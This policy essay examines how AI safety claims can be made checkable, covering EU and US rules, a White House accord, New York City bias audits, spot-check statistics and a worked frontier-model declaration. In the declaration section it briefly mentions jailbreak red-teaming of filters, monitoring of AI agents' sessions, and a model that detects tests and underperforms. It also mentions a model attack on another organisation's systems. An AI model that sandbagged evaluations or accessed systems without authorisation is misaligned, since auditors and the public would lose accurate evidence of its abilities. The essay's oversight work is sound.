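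None of this will produce evidence soon. An amendment postponed the duties for the listed systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before release. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception could become a loophole if few qualified evaluators exist.

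The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which is much closer to the amount needed for deterrence than the American states' fines are.

### The White House accord

The heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

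President Trump called the safety accord with major AI developers "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, a federal task force also told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a plan for their controls by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each will "aim to" have a board committee review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan reported that, as of 6 December, the auditors had no deadline for finishing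 their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything. Neither the accord's four layers nor the commitments made in December include publishing the auditor's findings.

Statements about the accord could still have legal consequences. If a company falsely announced that an outsider was auditing its protections against catastrophic cyberattacks, it might break California's ban on false statements about managing such risks.

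In September, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* that Anthropic had chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, to carry out these evaluations. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models. This partnership shows why a promise to hire an outside auditor needs a definition of independence, though it doesn't prove that Accenture would excuse a fault.

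### New York City's bias audits

New York City already requires audits of a much more common kind of AI, the automated tools that employers use to help choose whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an independent auditor must test the tool for racial and sex bias within the year before its use, and the employer must post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

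In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to job applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule a human decision. An employer that decides its recruiters have the final say can conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. It doesn't have to publish that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law.

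Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. A ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or kept the audits private. Fines are up to $1,500 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation, but an employer may fear a discrimination lawsuit more than an unlikely fine.

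The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that fines were unlikely. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

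The state frontier AI laws make it harder for a company to exempt itself, because they apply above set levels of computing power and revenue. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. But each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed "substantially" enough to need a new report. A company can use that discretion much as New York employers used theirs, and Google's dispute over Deep Think was about a similar question.

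### What each mechanism catches

| Mechanism | What it catches | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claims with published evidence | Claims that the evidence contradicts | Low to moderate; the company already has most of the evidence | The company claims only what it is sure to pass |
| Random spot checks | Common faults | Low for each declarant | Rare faults escape |
| Auditors assigned and paid independently | Faults that an auditor might excuse to keep a client | High; needs a levy or public money | The auditor lacks skill or access |
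| Re-checks of auditors | Careless or invented audit results | Moderate; depends on the share repeated | Both auditors have the same blind spot |
| Expiry on model change | Lapsed declarations | Moderate to high; needs repeat tests | The company decides what counts as a change |
| Incident reports | Faults that tests missed | Low | Nobody notices the incident, or the law's definition excludes it |
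| Public register | Missing, altered or expired declarations | Low | Nobody tests the entries |

Precise claims should come first, with evidence from every relevant test the company ran.

Spot checks work best where there are many declarants. If a checker tests 50 randomly chosen declarations and finds ten false, the share of false declarations overall is probably between 11% and 33%. Readers need an estimate like this to judge untested declarations. A public register would also show how many organisations declare, which researchers need to know to estimate b, the share of non-conforming organisations that declare anyway.

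There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an auditor would do better to sample claims within each company's documents than to sample companies. Suppose a developer makes 100 checkable claims and an auditor tests 20 at random. If ten of the 100 are false, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. Sampling therefore suits routine claims, but auditors should always test any claim that could lead to a catastrophe if it were false.

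In Gujarat, factory auditors became much more accurate when researchers assigned them, paid them from a central fund and re-checked their work. Illinois and New York already charge large developers the cost of administering their laws. The states could use a similar levy to pay auditors, although legislators would probably have to authorise it.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. New York's limit is also 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident, as OpenAI says happened with the attack on Hugging Face. The public can also file reports in California and Illinois, so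 a victim could alert officials before the company does.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California and Illinois, a loss of control that meets no other part of the definition counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's rules, and Illinois uses almost the same wording. A better rule would also cover any case where a model accesses another organisation's systems without authorisation. Both states will publish only anonymised totals, so readers won't be able to compare a company's incidents with its declarations.

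A useful register would include each declaration, its evidence, its expiry date, any later changes and any audit result. It should also record any decision that a rule doesn't apply, which Local Law 144 lets employers keep private. Illinois has taken a small step by requiring developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can verify claims more easily. If every company used the same fields, software could flag an expired declaration or a missing test the same day.

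### A customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online furniture shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about returns, and states on its website that the chatbot is "safe, accurate and respects your privacy". No single wrong answer would disprove this. The shop could write instead:

> On 3 November 2026, we tested version 4.2 of our returns assistant on 1,000 questions chosen at random from those customers asked in October. Two employees who didn't build it compared its answers with our returns policy and found 11 that would have misled a customer. The assistant can't see card numbers or issue refunds. It sends messages only to the two companies named below. This statement expires on 3 May 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its instructions, its tools or our returns policy.

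Eleven errors in 1,000 answers suggest a true error rate between about 0.6% and 2%. If each employee spent a minute on each answer, the test would take about 33 hours of staff time. The shop should also keep the questions and answers, with customers' details removed, so somebody else can repeat the marking.

A consumer agency or trade body could ask the chatbots of randomly selected shops 50 questions each, and investigate any shop whose chatbot gave three or more misleading answers. A shop with the declared error rate of 1.1% would have about a 2% chance of being investigated unnecessarily. If the real rate were 10%, the agency would have about an 89% chance of catching it. To check the privacy claim, the agency could record what the chatbot sends from a customer's browser, but it would need the shop's records to see where messages go after they reach the shop's server.

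These checks are enough because a wrong answer about a sofa usually does limited harm that the shop can put right, and a yearly audit by an assigned specialist would cost far more than most such errors. Customers can also seek compensation through courts or tribunals. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares.

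The company that supplies the chatbot is a better candidate for an audit, because one fault could affect hundreds of shops. Desai describes a new service that combines a SOC 2 security report with technical tests that assessors run on AI agents every quarter. If a supplier with 500 shops paid $50,000 a year for something similar, the cost would be $100 a year per shop. Each shop would still need to test its own instructions and returns policy, because the supplier's audit wouldn't cover them.

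The shop would need stronger checks if it let the chatbot issue refunds or change customers' accounts. It should limit the size of refunds, log every action and test the new powers before customers use them.

### A frontier model release

Suppose a developer announces that it has tested a new model under its safety framework and found the risk of cyberattacks "acceptable", but gives no limit and doesn't identify the version tested. A checkable declaration would divide the claim into parts. The figures below are illustrative.

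| Part | Checkable wording | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "All customers use the model identified by the hash below." | Compare signed records, and use secret questions to test the live service |
| Limit | "Before testing, we set a limit of 8 successful attacks on 40 simulated company networks." | Inspect a dated copy that the company lodged with the auditor before the test |
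| Result | "With safeguards off and ten attempts at each network, the model broke into 5. We ran the full test three times and report the highest score." | Repeat the test on 8 networks chosen at random, and inspect the logs of every run |
| Safeguards | "Outside testers spent 500 hours attacking the filters and found two universal jailbreaks. We blocked both, and another 100 hours of testing found no more." | Attack the filters with a separate team |
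| Internal use | "We monitored 98% of our AI agents' sessions in the three months before release." | Compare monitoring records with computing records, and interview staff |
| Expiry | "This declaration lapses after 90 days, or when we retrain the model, add a tool or loosen a filter." | Receive a signed notice of each change |

A release like this justifies using most of the mechanisms together. A public body would assign an auditor and pay for a moderate audit (AAL-2) from a levy on developers. A second auditor with the same access would repeat about a fifth of the tests. The developer would publish the declaration and audit findings in the register, report incidents, and withdraw the declaration if the model changed.

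The auditor should confirm the model's identity, the limit, the test result and the safeguards before release. Slower reviews, such as checking how the board handles warnings, could continue after release, with the register marking them as incomplete. The delay could be short if the auditor works alongside the developer's testers, but there would probably still be some delay, and a developer with close rivals would object to even a week.

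The Illinois audit would check less than this. It would happen only once a year, and the auditor could find the company compliant without repeating any safety tests.

Even the full set of checks wouldn't prove the model was safe. The model might detect the tests and perform below its ability, or have a dangerous ability that none of the 40 simulated networks required. Readers would learn from the declaration what the company tested and how the model performed, and could judge for themselves whether a limit of eight was too high.

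### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Companies can reasonably object to the cost if every AI product needs the same checks as a frontier release. Desai warns that expensive assurance would exclude smaller firms, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. Asking the furniture shop for 33 hours of staff time and an occasional spot check does that. Auditing a dozen frontier developers would cost $36 million a year, even at $3 million each. A flat levy would still burden the smallest of them most, so it should rise with revenue.

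Secrecy is a stronger objection, but an auditor can see dangerous details without making them public. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site, limit their note-taking and keep information confidential. Developers must also describe and justify what they redact from the published report.

Those rules do more to protect secrets than to keep redactions from misleading readers. The auditor should state whether any redaction hides something that would change the conclusion, as METR did in its pilot. Officials with suitable clearance should also be able to read the full report, because a company may be tempted to call an embarrassing finding a trade secret. Wider access raises the risk of a leak, so the most dangerous technical details could stay on the company's premises.

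A shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. The Pentagon cited such a shortage when it suspended outside certification for defence contractors, but it needed assessments of thousands of companies. Frontier AI has only about a dozen developers, so a few good teams could assess them all if they could find enough qualified people who don't depend on the developers for work.

If a government requires audits before qualified audit teams exist, companies may hire whoever is available and readers may trust the results too much. Illinois has until 2028 to avoid this. In 2027, the state could test several teams on records with planted faults and publish the results. It could then license the teams that did well and use the others' mistakes to improve its auditing standards. If too few teams passed, the state could limit the first audits to the claims with the most serious consequences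 and label the rest as unchecked.
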